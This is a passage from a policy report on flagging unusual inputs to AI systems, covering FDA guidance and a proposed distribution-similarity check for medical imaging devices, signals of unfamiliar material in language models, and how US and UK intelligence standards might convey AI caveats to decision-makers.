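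| Training data | The labelling gives sources, study sites, sample size and demographics | A private comparison with the images themselves |
| Uncertainty | Accuracy figures come with confidence intervals and results for important subgroups | An outlier judgement, with no error rate |

The draft includes a model card for a fictional program that screens heart recordings for "Disease X". According to the card, only 10% of the patients in the program's data were under 40, so its performance for them may be uncertain. This caution applies to every patient under 40. A DSA check, which the paper proposes extending to heart recordings, might classify a 35-year-old's recording as ordinary and a 60-year-old's as unusual. The card also lists a detection rate of 84%, with a confidence interval of 82.9% to 85%. That interval is for the average over all patients with the disease, not for those with unusual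 recordings.

Paragon's criticism of demographic categories applies only partly to this draft. The FDA also recommends reporting results separately by disease severity, hospital and imaging equipment, and testing on data from different hospitals than the training data. But manufacturers can only report on subgroups they think of, while DSA could flag an unusual combination that nobody anticipated.

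The FDA's approach can also warn users when a model suggests a diagnosis that few patients in its training data had. The draft gives the example of a rare form of a disease, and says users may benefit from knowing that the training data included only a few such patients. DSA can't give this warning because it checks the scan before the model has suggested a diagnosis. A doctor who gets a DSA alert would also need a description of the training data to work out what is unusual about the scan.

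### The status of the guidance

The FDA issued the draft on 7 January 2025 and had not finalised it by the start of October 2026. It asked for comments on what to tell users about AI devices and how. Two trade associations replied that the draft partly repeated existing guidance, according to *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions* (McCarty, 2025).

The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* puts the final version of the draft guidance on the "B-list" of documents the agency will publish if resources permit. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising it is now a top priority for fiscal 2027. The FDA has already finalised a related guide to planned changes in AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Some requirements are binding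 whatever happens to the draft. For example, makers of software that alerts radiologists to urgent scans must document the limitations of their algorithms.

Paragon Health Institute maintains that DSA itself would need no FDA approval because it only judges whether a device suits a patient, but this is doubtful. US law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions, but Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* lists as a condition that the software not be intended to analyse medical images, and DSA would analyse them. Even without the exemption, DSA would be a medical device only if the FDA considered it intended for a medical purpose such as diagnosis. If a manufacturer built DSA into its own device, the draft would call for a description of it, as for any algorithm that checks input quality.

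### Who chooses the measure and the threshold

Different similarity measures can disagree about the same scan. One method on Paragon's list, cosine similarity, compares the direction of two lists of numbers:

cosine similarity of a and b = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

If one image gives the list (1, 2, 2) and another gives (2, 4, 4), the result is 18 ÷ (3 × 6) = 1, a perfect match, even though every number has doubled. If the numbers measured brightness, this method would not detect that a scanner had made every image twice as bright. Another method on the list compares brightness and contrast and could catch the change, but it might also flag harmless differences. The tests of image detectors showed that no single measure suits every kind of unfamiliar input.

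The paper doesn't settle who would make these choices. A manufacturer that ran DSA itself would have a commercial reason to set a lenient threshold, because hospitals may avoid a device that often warns against its own use. Or it might prefer a strict one, so that it could blame doctors who ignored the warnings. An outside vendor would have less of a stake in any one device but would still depend on manufacturers for access to their training images. Either could publish how often DSA flags scans and how accurate the device is on flagged and unflagged scans, without revealing any training images.

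In its draft, the FDA warns of a similar problem: a strict filter for poor-quality images can make a device look more accurate by rejecting difficult cases, whose patients then get no result. Suppose 1,000 patients have a tumour, a filter rejects 100 of their scans, and the device finds 855 of the other 900 tumours. Its reported detection rate is 95%. The FDA recommends checking the worst case, in which the device would have failed on every rejected scan. The detection rate would then be 85.5%. The same check would suit DSA if doctors usually avoided the device after a warning.

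### Whether outliers fare worse

DSA helps only if devices make more mistakes or report less reliable confidence on the scans it flags. In the earlier examples, Park and colleagues' lung-sound classifier was nearly useless with a different stethoscope, but Liu and colleagues' AI for predicting professions still beat unaided people on unfamiliar biographies.

The paper suggests a pilot at the Veterans Health Administration, which serves over 9.1 million veterans at 1,380 facilities. Researchers could run a device on every scan, hide the DSA warnings from doctors, and later compare the device's errors on flagged and unflagged scans. The pilot would have to be large. If DSA flagged 2% of 10,000 scans and 5% of those patients had the disease, only ten flagged patients would have it. If the device detected eight of them, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from about 44%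 to 97%.

Developers can do some testing without new patients. The FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* includes DRAGen, a program that creates virtual images from real ones to explore what errors a classifier might make on new populations. DRAGen assesses the classifier as a whole, so it can't show whether a particular patient's scan is a problem.

### Liability after a warning

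The paper mentions lawsuits as a possible result of unreliable devices but doesn't discuss a doctor who proceeds after a warning. If the device then misses a tumour, the patient's lawyer could use the warning as evidence that the doctor knew of the risk. A doctor who avoided the device and missed the same tumour might have to explain why they didn't use it. US courts generally ask what a reasonably careful doctor would have done, but there is no established practice for using this tool because it isn't in use yet.

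The doctor would have some defence, because using the output with less confidence is one of the three recommended responses. Recording the reasons, or having a colleague do a second reading, would strengthen that defence. But if doctors always had to take such precautions to proceed, they might find it easier to avoid the device even when it would have helped.

A manufacturer might argue that it had passed the risk on to the doctor by giving a warning. Paragon lists a "good faith effort" to improve safety among the reasons for manufacturers to offer DSA. But the FDA's draft cautions that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it. Although this advice concerns the authorisation of devices and doesn't settle who pays damages, it suggests that a warning may not be enough if a device often fails for a whole class of patients.

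### Unequal access

Patients from under-represented groups might get outlier warnings more often, at least where group differences are visible in the images, as skin tone is in photographs of moles. If, for example, DSA flagged 5% of patients from a well-represented group and 20% from an under-represented one, and doctors avoided the device after every warning, patients in the under-represented group would lose access to it four times as often.

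Paragon answers that judging individual scans is fairer than judging groups. A rule that excluded the whole under-represented group would deny the device to all 100 patients, while DSA would deny it to 20. But if a hospital now uses the device for everyone, adopting DSA would create a difference in access where there was none. Whether those 20 patients would be better off without the device depends on how often it is wrong about them, which nobody has measured.

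Equipment could have a similar effect. If most training images came from new scanners, DSA might flag nearly every scan at a rural hospital with an old one. That would be a good reason to test the device on the old scanner, but until someone did, the hospital would have paid for a device whose findings nearly always came with a warning. Comparing flags and errors by patient group and scanner would show whether the warnings were protecting patients or only excluding them from the device's benefits.

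The three responses also require different resources. After a warning, a large hospital can ask a specialist for a second reading, but a small one may have no specialist and avoid the device instead. Patients with equally unusual scans could then get different care, even if DSA gave them the same result.

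## Signs of unfamiliar material in language-model analysis

DSA would need access to the images used to develop a device. A company that uses a language model to summarise and draw conclusions from reports usually has no training data to compare them with, because few developers publish theirs. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), developers' average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year, and training data was among the subjects they were most secretive about. The index had added companies and criteria, so the averages are not strictly comparable.

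Orr's *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026) explains that California and the European Union now require developers to summarise their training data. A summary can't show whether the data cover a particular topic well. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published the summaries that EU law requires. Developers often disclose no more about the training data for models that anyone can download. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable releases and found none with a full account of the training data. The UK's data protection regulator also found that many developers did not sufficiently understand whether their training sets contained personal data, according to National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection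 Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model*.

Training in stages also makes the probability a language model gives to a prompt a less direct measure of how common such text was in the original data. The model first learns to predict the next word in vast amounts of text, and later training, which turns it into an assistant, changes the probabilities it gives to text. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect of this later training in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. Given the start of a sentence about which sport "Michael Batkin" plays, the model continued with "Pickleball". Asked the same thing as a question in a chat, it replied that it could find no record of such a sports figure. The name was equally unfamiliar both times, but later training had taught the model to respond differently in a chat.

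### Topics, formats and combinations

A report can be unfamiliar to a language model because of its topic, its format or the way it combines familiar facts. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested a change of format in *At the Edge of Understanding* by adding single-character typos to 5% of the words in multiple-choice exam questions. Accuracy fell from 67% to 51% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 82% to 75% for GPT-4o mini and from 91% to 86% for GPT-5-thinking-nano. These are small models from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones may lose less accuracy. Typos are common on the web, so the models' training data probably included many of them, though perhaps few in exam questions.

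Unfamiliar combinations of familiar things are harder to detect. Suppose a report states that a famous company has replaced its well-known chief executive with its finance director. The company and both people may be familiar, but the model may still name the old chief executive in its summary, because it has seen that name with the company's thousands of times. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes this mechanism, in which a frequent association from training outweighs the evidence in the prompt.

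*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) trained existing models further on 4,000 sentences about 50 pairs of invented people, varying only how often each person appeared with a particular institution. This changed which person the models later preferred as an answer. The order of the names can matter too. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) found that models recognised a fact more readily when it began with the more common name than when the same fact began with the rarer one.

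No single score covers all of these cases. The main candidates measure different things, and some are available only to the developer:

| Signal | What it measures | Who can compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Distance in the model's internal representations | Distance from a chosen set of texts | The developer, or anyone if the model is downloadable |
| Distance in a separate text-comparison model | Distance from a chosen set of texts | Anyone who has the texts |
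| Frequency in training text | How often the model met a name or phrase | The developer, or anyone if the data are public |
| Exact matches with training text | Shared wording | The developer, or anyone if the data are public |
| Internal features for known names | Whether the model recognises a name | The developer, or anyone if the model is downloadable |
| The model's own statement | A mixture of familiarity, uncertainty and later training | Any user |

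### Distance in internal representations

Suresh and colleagues measure distance with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the language model's internal list of numbers from a few active "features". Each feature stands for a pattern that recurs in text. An unusual input needs more features, or rarer ones, and the autoencoder rebuilds it less accurately. The researchers combine these signs in an energy score:

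energy = rebuilding error ÷ median error on reference text + Σ strength of feature × log((1 − p) ÷ p)

Here p is the share of the reference text in which a feature is active. A feature active 1% of the time adds 4.6 times its strength, one active half the time adds nothing, and one active 90% of the time subtracts 2.2 times its strength.

To test the method on text that was certainly unfamiliar, the researchers trained a small model on simple stories that should have contained no typos. When they put a typo in every word, the number of active features rose by nearly 30%. For Llama 3.1 8B, they used an autoencoder that another group had trained on chatbot conversations. The score for that model therefore measures how far a text is from those conversations, not from Llama's own training data.

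A simpler method turns each text into a list of numbers and calculates its cosine similarity to reference texts. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a simple detector of this kind as highly effective. A customer who can't see inside a commercial model can use this method with a separate, downloadable model. The result shows whether a report is unlike the reference texts, but not whether the commercial model has difficulty with it.

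Some out-of-distribution detectors judge a model's answer rather than its source material, which makes them closer to confidence scores than to flags for atypical input. For example, *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) treats each possible next word as a label and adapts out-of-distribution detectors from image classification to catch hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements, in reasoning tasks.

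### Frequency in training text

Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, tested frequency directly using RedPajama, a family of models from 2023 with public training data. They built an index of 1.3 trillion tokens and counted how often phrases from questions and answers occurred in it. They then trained simple classifiers to recognise wrong answers, using equal numbers of right and wrong ones, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows results for a small decision tree:

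| Question set | Accuracy using answer probability | Accuracy with prompt probability and frequencies added | Five-token phrases missing from training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.3% | 78.1% | 32.0% |
| NQ-Open | 58.8% | 72.7% | 44.4% |
| CoQA | 71.2% | 72.8% | 24.8% |

The large gain on NQ-Open is uncertain. A simple threshold on answer probability scored 64.2% there, better than the tree that used only this probability, and its results varied by about 13 points between runs. The table also doesn't show the effect of frequency separately from that of the prompt's probability. The frequency of phrases in the question, used alone, predicted errors only weakly on the first two sets, with an AUROC of about 0.6.

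CoQA is the closest of the three to document analysis, because each question comes with a passage that contains the answer. The frequency of the question's phrases had no measurable relation to errors. The frequency of the answer was a useful sign of errors, but less so when the researchers accepted answers that only roughly matched the expected wording. A model may not need to have seen much about a topic before when the evidence is in the document.

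Frequency was even less useful in a test of medical coding. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) asked models, including GPT-5.2, to match medical terms to standard codes. How often a model invented a code for a concept had a correlation of only −0.04 with how common the concept was. But the researchers counted concepts in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries, so a concept that was rare there may have been common in the training text.

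A user without access to the training data could ask the model how well known something is. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, checked such judgements for OLMo, a family of models with fully public training data. They counted how often 2,000 names of people, places, organisations, artworks and products appeared in 7.4 trillion tokens, and asked the models which of two names was more popular. The larger model's ranking had an average correlation of 0.80 with the counts.

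This figure is less impressive than it looks because the researchers used only the 200 rarest and 200 most common names of each type from a larger sample. A ranking that separated these two groups perfectly but ordered the names within each at random would have a correlation of 0.75. Among the rare names alone, the model's correlation was 0.31. The model could tell famous names from obscure ones but was poor at distinguishing rare names from very rare ones, which matters more for flagging atypical data.

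An outsider who can download a model can also estimate training-data frequencies from the model itself. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found that the more often two names occur in training text, the more simply the model tends to represent the relation between them, such as the one between a band and its lead singer. An outsider who sees only a model's outputs can do less. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) gives a model the start of a text and measures how closely its continuations resemble the rest. This helps show whether the model trained on that text, but not how well the model has learned the subject.

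### What a match with training text shows

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that lets users look for the wording of an answer in the training data. The tool searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, and finds the longest passages of the answer that occur in them word for word, without crossing from one sentence into the next. It keeps the passages that are long or contain uncommon words, retrieves up to ten documents for each and ranks the documents by relevance to the whole conversation. This took about 4.5 seconds for an average answer of 458 tokens. Any developer could offer the same service for its own models, but outsiders can run it only where the training data are public.

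In one example, OLMo generated the claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the tool found the same words in the training data. The user could then open the document and often follow a link to the original web page. The match shows only that someone wrote those words. The page may be fictional or wrong, or it may quote the claim to deny it. For example, the words "the drug is safe for children" would match a document containing "the company falsely claimed that the drug is safe for children". The tool's developers warn users not to treat the documents as supporting evidence or as the cause of the model's output.

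Very common wording can be a bad sign. Zhang and colleagues found that the most frequent answers were often wrong. In some cases the model had written only "Q:", copying the layout of a quiz instead of answering the question.

A missing match is no better as a sign of error. Nearly half of the five-token phrases in the NQ-Open questions were missing from RedPajama's training text, although many were as ordinary as "asked king to send him". A true statement in new words has no match, and neither does an accurate summary of a report published yesterday. The tool can also miss a source that the model learned from. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables, where each new name interrupted the matching passage. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, the tool scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival on a measure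 of how highly it ranked the true source.

A tool of this kind can help a reader find documents to check, but flagging every unmatched sentence would raise many false alarms.

### Features that respond to known names

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found features in Google's Gemma 2 models that respond to names the model knows, and others that respond to names it doesn't. The researchers counted a basketball player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. The features therefore track what the model can recall, which depends on its training data but doesn't measure that data directly. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature in the smaller model, the model refused nearly every question.

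Lindsey and colleagues traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline are active by default in a chat, and features for familiar names, such as Michael Jordan, suppress them. This can go wrong when a name is familiar but the model lacks the answer. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Some familiarity features were active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The researchers selected these examples from their successes, and their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

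Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured the gap between recognising a name and knowing the facts by asking four Polish models who or what various famous, obscure and invented names referred to. Before the models began to answer, their internal activity separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00, even in the smallest model. Yet that model correctly described only 6 of 42 famous athletes, compared with 33 for the largest. Under stricter grading, the figures were 0 and 19.

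Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* why a familiarity signal misses some errors. They sorted wrong answers by how strongly the model had relied on its associations with the subject. For instance, Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", so a model may give Chicago as his birthplace. In Llama 3, detectors separated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93 when the errors did not rely on such associations, but only 0.48 to 0.69 when they did. Errors that relied on associations made up about 1% of answers on the least popular subjects but 14% on the most popular, where a flag for unfamiliar names would rarely appear.

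A graded familiarity score may also work better in some models than in others. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) tested 12 models on 1,200 real Polish names, using Wikipedia page views to measure popularity. The score's correlation with page views was 0.28 to 0.57 in models with extensive Polish training and at most 0.11 in the Gemma and Qwen models, although these too could tell real names from invented ones. The largest Polish Bielik model's share of correct answers rose from 6% for the least viewed names to 68% for the most viewed. On average, however, detectors that examined the finished answers predicted errors better than the familiarity score did.

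### The model's own statement

Any user can ask a language model to mention when material is unfamiliar, but the model may not do so even when there is a clear internal sign of unfamiliarity. In the first of Brzezinka's studies, the four models gave 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of whom were obscure or invented. The models declined twice and hedged once.

Whether a model declines questions about unfamiliar material depends largely on later training. In the study of 12 models, only Gemma-4-12B declined questions without being told to. Brzezinka raised its refusal rate on well-known names from 24% to 100% by weakening its internal familiarity signal, and lowered the rate on unknown names from 73% to zero by strengthening it. The names stayed the same, so a refusal rate reflects how a model uses this signal as well as what it was trained on.

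Training a model to decline questions works best for the errors that are already easiest to detect. Cheang and colleagues trained a model to refuse questions it had got wrong. It refused 82% of those where the error did not rely on associations with the subject, but only 33% when they instead trained it on errors that did. A statement such as "I have little information about this company" is a reason to check, but its absence isn't a sign that the material is familiar.

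A model can also detect a problem and still answer incorrectly. Judging by its written reasoning, GPT-5-thinking-nano mostly detected the typos in Suresh and colleagues' questions, but its accuracy still fell.

### A reference set in place of the training data

*OODBench* (2026) argues that "outside the training distribution" has no clear meaning for large models that process both images and text, because the usual tests with unseen categories need a fixed list of known ones, and data from the open web have no such list.

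Even "in the training data" is hard to define, because it depends on how much overlap counts. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected texts that a model could complete word for word, deleted every exact copy from its training data and retrained it from scratch. The new model could still complete about 40% of them. When the researchers also removed partial copies, the figure fell to about 1%. Many of the remaining texts had near-duplicates in the data or followed a predictable pattern, such as counting.

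The objection is a good reason not to draw a sharp line around the training data. But familiarity can vary by degree, as Brzezinka's results for the most and least viewed names show. A flag also doesn't have to refer to the training data. A company can compare each new report with a reference set, such as the reports on which it tested the system. The flag then means "unlike the cases we have checked", which is a clear claim that the company can verify without the developer's help.

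Suppose a company has checked a model's summaries of 400 typed English inspection reports. It uses a separate text-comparison model to calculate each report's average distance from the five most similar others, and 20 of the 400 have an average above 0.30. With a threshold of 0.30, the company would flag about 5% of similar new reports. It would also flag a new report with an average distance of 0.42, even if the language model had seen thousands like it in training. That would not necessarily be a false alarm, because the company has no evidence of how well the system handles such reports. DSA would give a device's testing images extra weight for much the same reason.

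*Trust The Typical* (2026) flags prompts that differ from a reference set of acceptable text, so a safety filter doesn't need examples of every kind of harmful request.

The reference set has to resemble the work in task and format as well as topic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a test of a language model also depends on the prompt format, the scoring rules and the judges. If the company checked only one-page summaries, those checks are weak evidence of whether the model can compare ten reports and identify a cause, even when the reports are typical. The company should record the task and format with each case and flag a request when either is new.

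A single distance for a whole report can miss one strange paragraph, so the company should compare passages as well. Neither comparison will reliably detect a new combination of familiar facts, such as the change of chief executive. Someone has to check the summary against the report to catch that error.

The company also needs to keep the results of its checks, because a typical report may resemble old ones that the system summarised badly. If the developer replaces the model that writes the summaries, the distances from the separate text-comparison model stay the same, but the old results no longer show how well the system performs. The company would have to run the reference cases again before it could take any reassurance from the absence of a flag.

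## Caveats on AI-based findings in intelligence assessments

In government intelligence work, the person who sees a flag about atypical data is seldom the one who makes the decision. An AI system may transcribe a phone call or count vehicles in a satellite image. An analyst then combines the result with other reports, and a minister or general reads a page or two of conclusions. The flag can get lost at either step, and there is limited space for it alongside other doubts about the evidence. Intelligence agencies already have rules for expressing doubt, and flags have to follow them.

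### Likelihood and confidence in the US rules

US intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. McMahon's *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024) traces the directive to a law that Congress passed after a faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes.

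The directive requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods. ODNI also encourages them to explain which sources matter most to the main judgements. They should name the causes of any uncertainty, explain how these affect the analysis and, where appropriate, list signs that would change it. Although the directive never mentions AI, an atypical input that a finding relies on is a cause of uncertainty in this sense.

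ODNI separates likelihood, the chance of an event, from confidence, which is how firm a basis the analyst has for judging that chance. Confidence depends on the evidence, the reasoning and the analyst's knowledge of the topic. For example, someone who has tested a coin can say with high confidence that heads has an even chance. Someone who knows nothing about two candidates in a foreign election might also give each an even chance, but with low confidence. Analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, as in "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely."

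AI developers and ODNI use the word "confidence" differently. A classifier's confidence score of 90% is an estimated probability of something narrow, such as that an image shows a missile launcher, and ODNI would call that a likelihood. The atypical-input flag concerns the basis for that estimate, so it belongs under what ODNI calls confidence. An official who reads "AI confidence: 90%" as "high confidence" has mistaken a likelihood for a level of confidence, which the directive treats separately.

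### The UK's yardstick and confidence rating

The UK makes the same distinction. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for British analysts, requires a standard set of terms for likelihood, the Probability Yardstick. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the ranges, which differ slightly from the American ones:

| US term | US range | UK term | UK range (approximate) |
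|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% or more |

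US intelligence analysts would call a 40% estimate "unlikely", while UK analysts would call it a "realistic possibility". PHIA prefers words to numbers because most intelligence judgements don't come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise.

Analysts express confidence separately, with an Analytical Confidence Rating of High, Moderate or Low. They base it on the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the situation is. In a supporting statement, they give the source of the remaining uncertainty and its effect and, where appropriate, explain how to increase confidence. These details cover most of what a reader needs to know about an atypical input, so British analysts could report one without a new form. In the Common Analytical Standards, PHIA (2025) also asks analysts to identify their most important sources and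 record their methods.

### Rules on AI

Neither country has rewritten these published standards for AI. Amendments to the US directive since 2015 concern annual training and the ombuds, an official who handles analysts' complaints about bias and political pressure. The two UK documents, both from March 2025, don't mention AI.

The main US rules on AI are in a separate directive, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Agencies must tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, for example with a watermark, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent it. Staff remain responsible for analysis that draws on AI and must be able to challenge or reject its findings. Agencies must also test their systems for unexpected shifts in performance and, as far as practical, keep records that link each system's inputs to its outputs.

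A watermark shows that AI was involved, but not whether the input was atypical. If every machine transcript carries the same mark, an analyst has no reason to treat the transcript of a call in a rare dialect differently from the rest. A record of which inputs produced which outputs could be more useful, because a flag on the recording could carry over to the transcript and later reports.

A US standard covers how to cite open-source and commercial information, including services that use AI, according to ExecutiveGov. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) reports that ODNI is working on further policy and standards. CIA analysts are already experimenting with ways to evaluate and cite AI-based insights, but how much confidence should accompany those insights is an open question, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence,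 But Not the System Around It*.

McMahon, a US intelligence analyst, argues for amending Directive 203 itself. Analysts must already describe their "methodologies", which could include a caveat about AI, but they may not know that AI processed the material they received. Under McMahon's proposed wording, analysts who use generative AI would have to rely on their own judgement and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. McMahon deliberately leaves out the large volume of data that AI merely processes, so the amendment would not cover a mistranscribed phone call, even though atypical input can easily cause errors at that stage.

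### The Alan Turing Institute study

The most direct evidence of what decision-makers want comes from a UK study, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), which examined how analysts should present AI-based intelligence to senior officials. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation commissioned the study from researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The researchers interviewed or held focus groups with 30 people, including analysts and other officials. They then ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials discussed a threat to an election, using invented results from a plausible AI classifier.

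The officials questioned the AI's results much more closely than they normally question other intelligence. All were uncomfortable with a model whose workings nobody could interpret, and they wanted corroboration from sources they could understand. They trusted AI more to identify events than to explain their causes. They considered its results a good reason to investigate, but not enough on their own to justify high-stakes action.

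A minority of participants asked for technical details, such as how developers had trained and tested the model and how it had performed in the past. They led the discussion, and others had trouble joining in. One participant knew too little about AI to feel comfortable making a decision.

The officials knew researchers were watching them, and they discussed only one scenario. The study recorded what they asked for but did not test whether it improved their decisions. Hughes and colleagues expected officials to ask for less reassurance as AI became more familiar, so officials may be less wary now than in early 2024.

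Requiring corroboration is especially sensible for atypical inputs, provided it comes from a different kind of source. Two transcription systems trained on similar recordings may make the same mistakes with callers who speak a rare dialect, so their agreement would prove little. A satellite image of the place the callers mentioned would be better evidence. But corroboration takes time, and Hughes and colleagues warn that checking AI results by hand could use up the time AI saves.

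### From many measures to one rating

Hughes and colleagues propose simplifying technical information as it moves towards the decision-maker. The analyst starts with details such as error rates at different thresholds and the origin of the training data. These become two measures, the model's accuracy and its historic consistency. The analyst then combines these into one "statistical confidence" rating, which helps determine the Yardstick term and the confidence statement. The decision-maker sees only the final assessment but can ask for more detail, perhaps in a technical annex. Before high-stakes meetings, experts would offer short optional briefings.

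Accuracy, consistency and calibration error are averages, so good overall figures can hide poor results on rare inputs. Suppose a transcription system gets 92% of calls right, year after year, but has correctly transcribed only 10 of 20 calls in a rare dialect. An analyst who used only accuracy and consistency would rate a transcript of a dialect call as highly as any other. Checking the two measures behind that rating wouldn't reveal the problem, because neither shows results for the dialect separately.

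The analyst could instead use the system's accuracy on similar calls, but with only 20 of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 70%. So nobody knows how well the system handles the dialect, and the analyst can convey that more easily with a flag than with a number.

*Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021) also rates whole systems. It gives each one 0 to 3 points for each of the nine tradecraft standards in Directive 203, such as sourcing, uncertainty and analysis of alternatives. In its illustrative ratings, a tool that links chat messages to objects tracked on video gets 17 of 27 points. It gets none for alternatives, which Blasch et al. consider acceptable for a tool that reports in real time. A tool that searches and links documents from many sources gets 25. Such a score can help an agency choose a tool, but it doesn't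 change with the data an analyst puts into the tool. The scorecard would be more useful if it gave top marks for uncertainty only to tools that flag atypical inputs.

The "knowledge limits" principle from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes closer to such a flag. In McMahon's summary of the final 2021 version, a system should operate only under the conditions for which it was designed and when it is confident enough in its output. Blasch and colleagues, who cite a 2020 draft, have "or" instead of "and". The "or" wording would allow a confident transcript of a dialect the system wasn't designed for, which the "and" wording would rule out.

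Applying the principle strictly would mean withholding the transcript. This may go too far for intelligence work, since an analyst can still use a doubtful transcript to decide where to look next. Flagging the transcript keeps the lead while making clear that it needs checking.

### Questions without precedent

In *Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs*, Ellison (2026) explains to analysts that AI predictions are statistical estimates, made by interpolation (within the range of the model's data) or extrapolation (beyond it). A model that learned from convoys of 10 to 50 vehicles interpolates when it makes an estimate for a convoy of 30 and extrapolates when it makes one for a convoy of 200. In both cases, the estimate's usefulness depends partly on whether present conditions resemble those that produced the data. Decision-makers usually ask about individual cases, for which Ellison says such estimates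 are less accurate than for the average of a group.

Ellison also points out that many intelligence questions concern events that are unprecedented or practically unique, for which there may be too little data to use AI at all. And if nearly every question is atypical, nearly every finding will carry a flag, and analysts will soon stop reading the flags.

Flags should work better on narrower tasks, such as transcribing a call or recognising a vehicle, for which an agency can build a reference set of checked cases. Analysts can reflect the novelty of the overall question in the confidence rating, which already allows for a complex or fast-changing situation. An analyst might then report low confidence because no government has faced such a crisis before, and separately flag a transcript the software may have got wrong.

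### One rating or a separate flag

There is a good case for giving decision-makers a single rating, because they have little time. One participant in the Turing Institute study thought a report had gone wrong if it required any skill to interpret. Hughes and colleagues mention evidence to the UK's Covid-19 Inquiry that Boris Johnson, then prime minister, struggled with statistics and graphs. They also report a concern that details about an AI tool could lead readers to give it more weight than other sources.

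The division of responsibility between analysts and decision-makers is another argument for a single rating. In *AI and Expertise*, an article in a CIA journal, Martin describes intelligence as the work of gathering and making sense of information, which decision-makers delegate to intelligence officers. The Turing Institute's proposal likewise makes the analyst responsible for evaluating the AI's error rates and allowing for them. A minister who receives a raw flag has to do part of the analyst's job with less knowledge.

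A single rating doesn't show why a finding is weak, and the reason often determines what to do about it. Suppose two assessments are both rated "Moderate". One is uncertain because its sources contradict each other, which might take months to resolve. The other depends on a transcript that a linguist could check in an hour. A minister who knew this might act on the first now but wait for the linguist's check before acting on the second.

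Several assessments may also share a weakness. If three of them rely on the same software's transcripts of the same dialect, a single error could undermine all three, but their "Moderate" ratings will look like separate doubts. Offering details on request works only if readers know what to ask, and a "Moderate" rating would not prompt a minister to ask about dialects.

The exercise with 16 officials did not compare these formats, and medical studies have rarely tested whether a separate flag improves decisions. Still, the arguments for merging are mostly about decision-makers, so they don't justify hiding a flag from the analyst. A flag should reach the minister only if the finding relies on the atypical input, nobody can check the input in time, and the answer could affect the decision. The flag can then be a plain-language sentence, with technical measures in an annex.

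### Removing one report at a time

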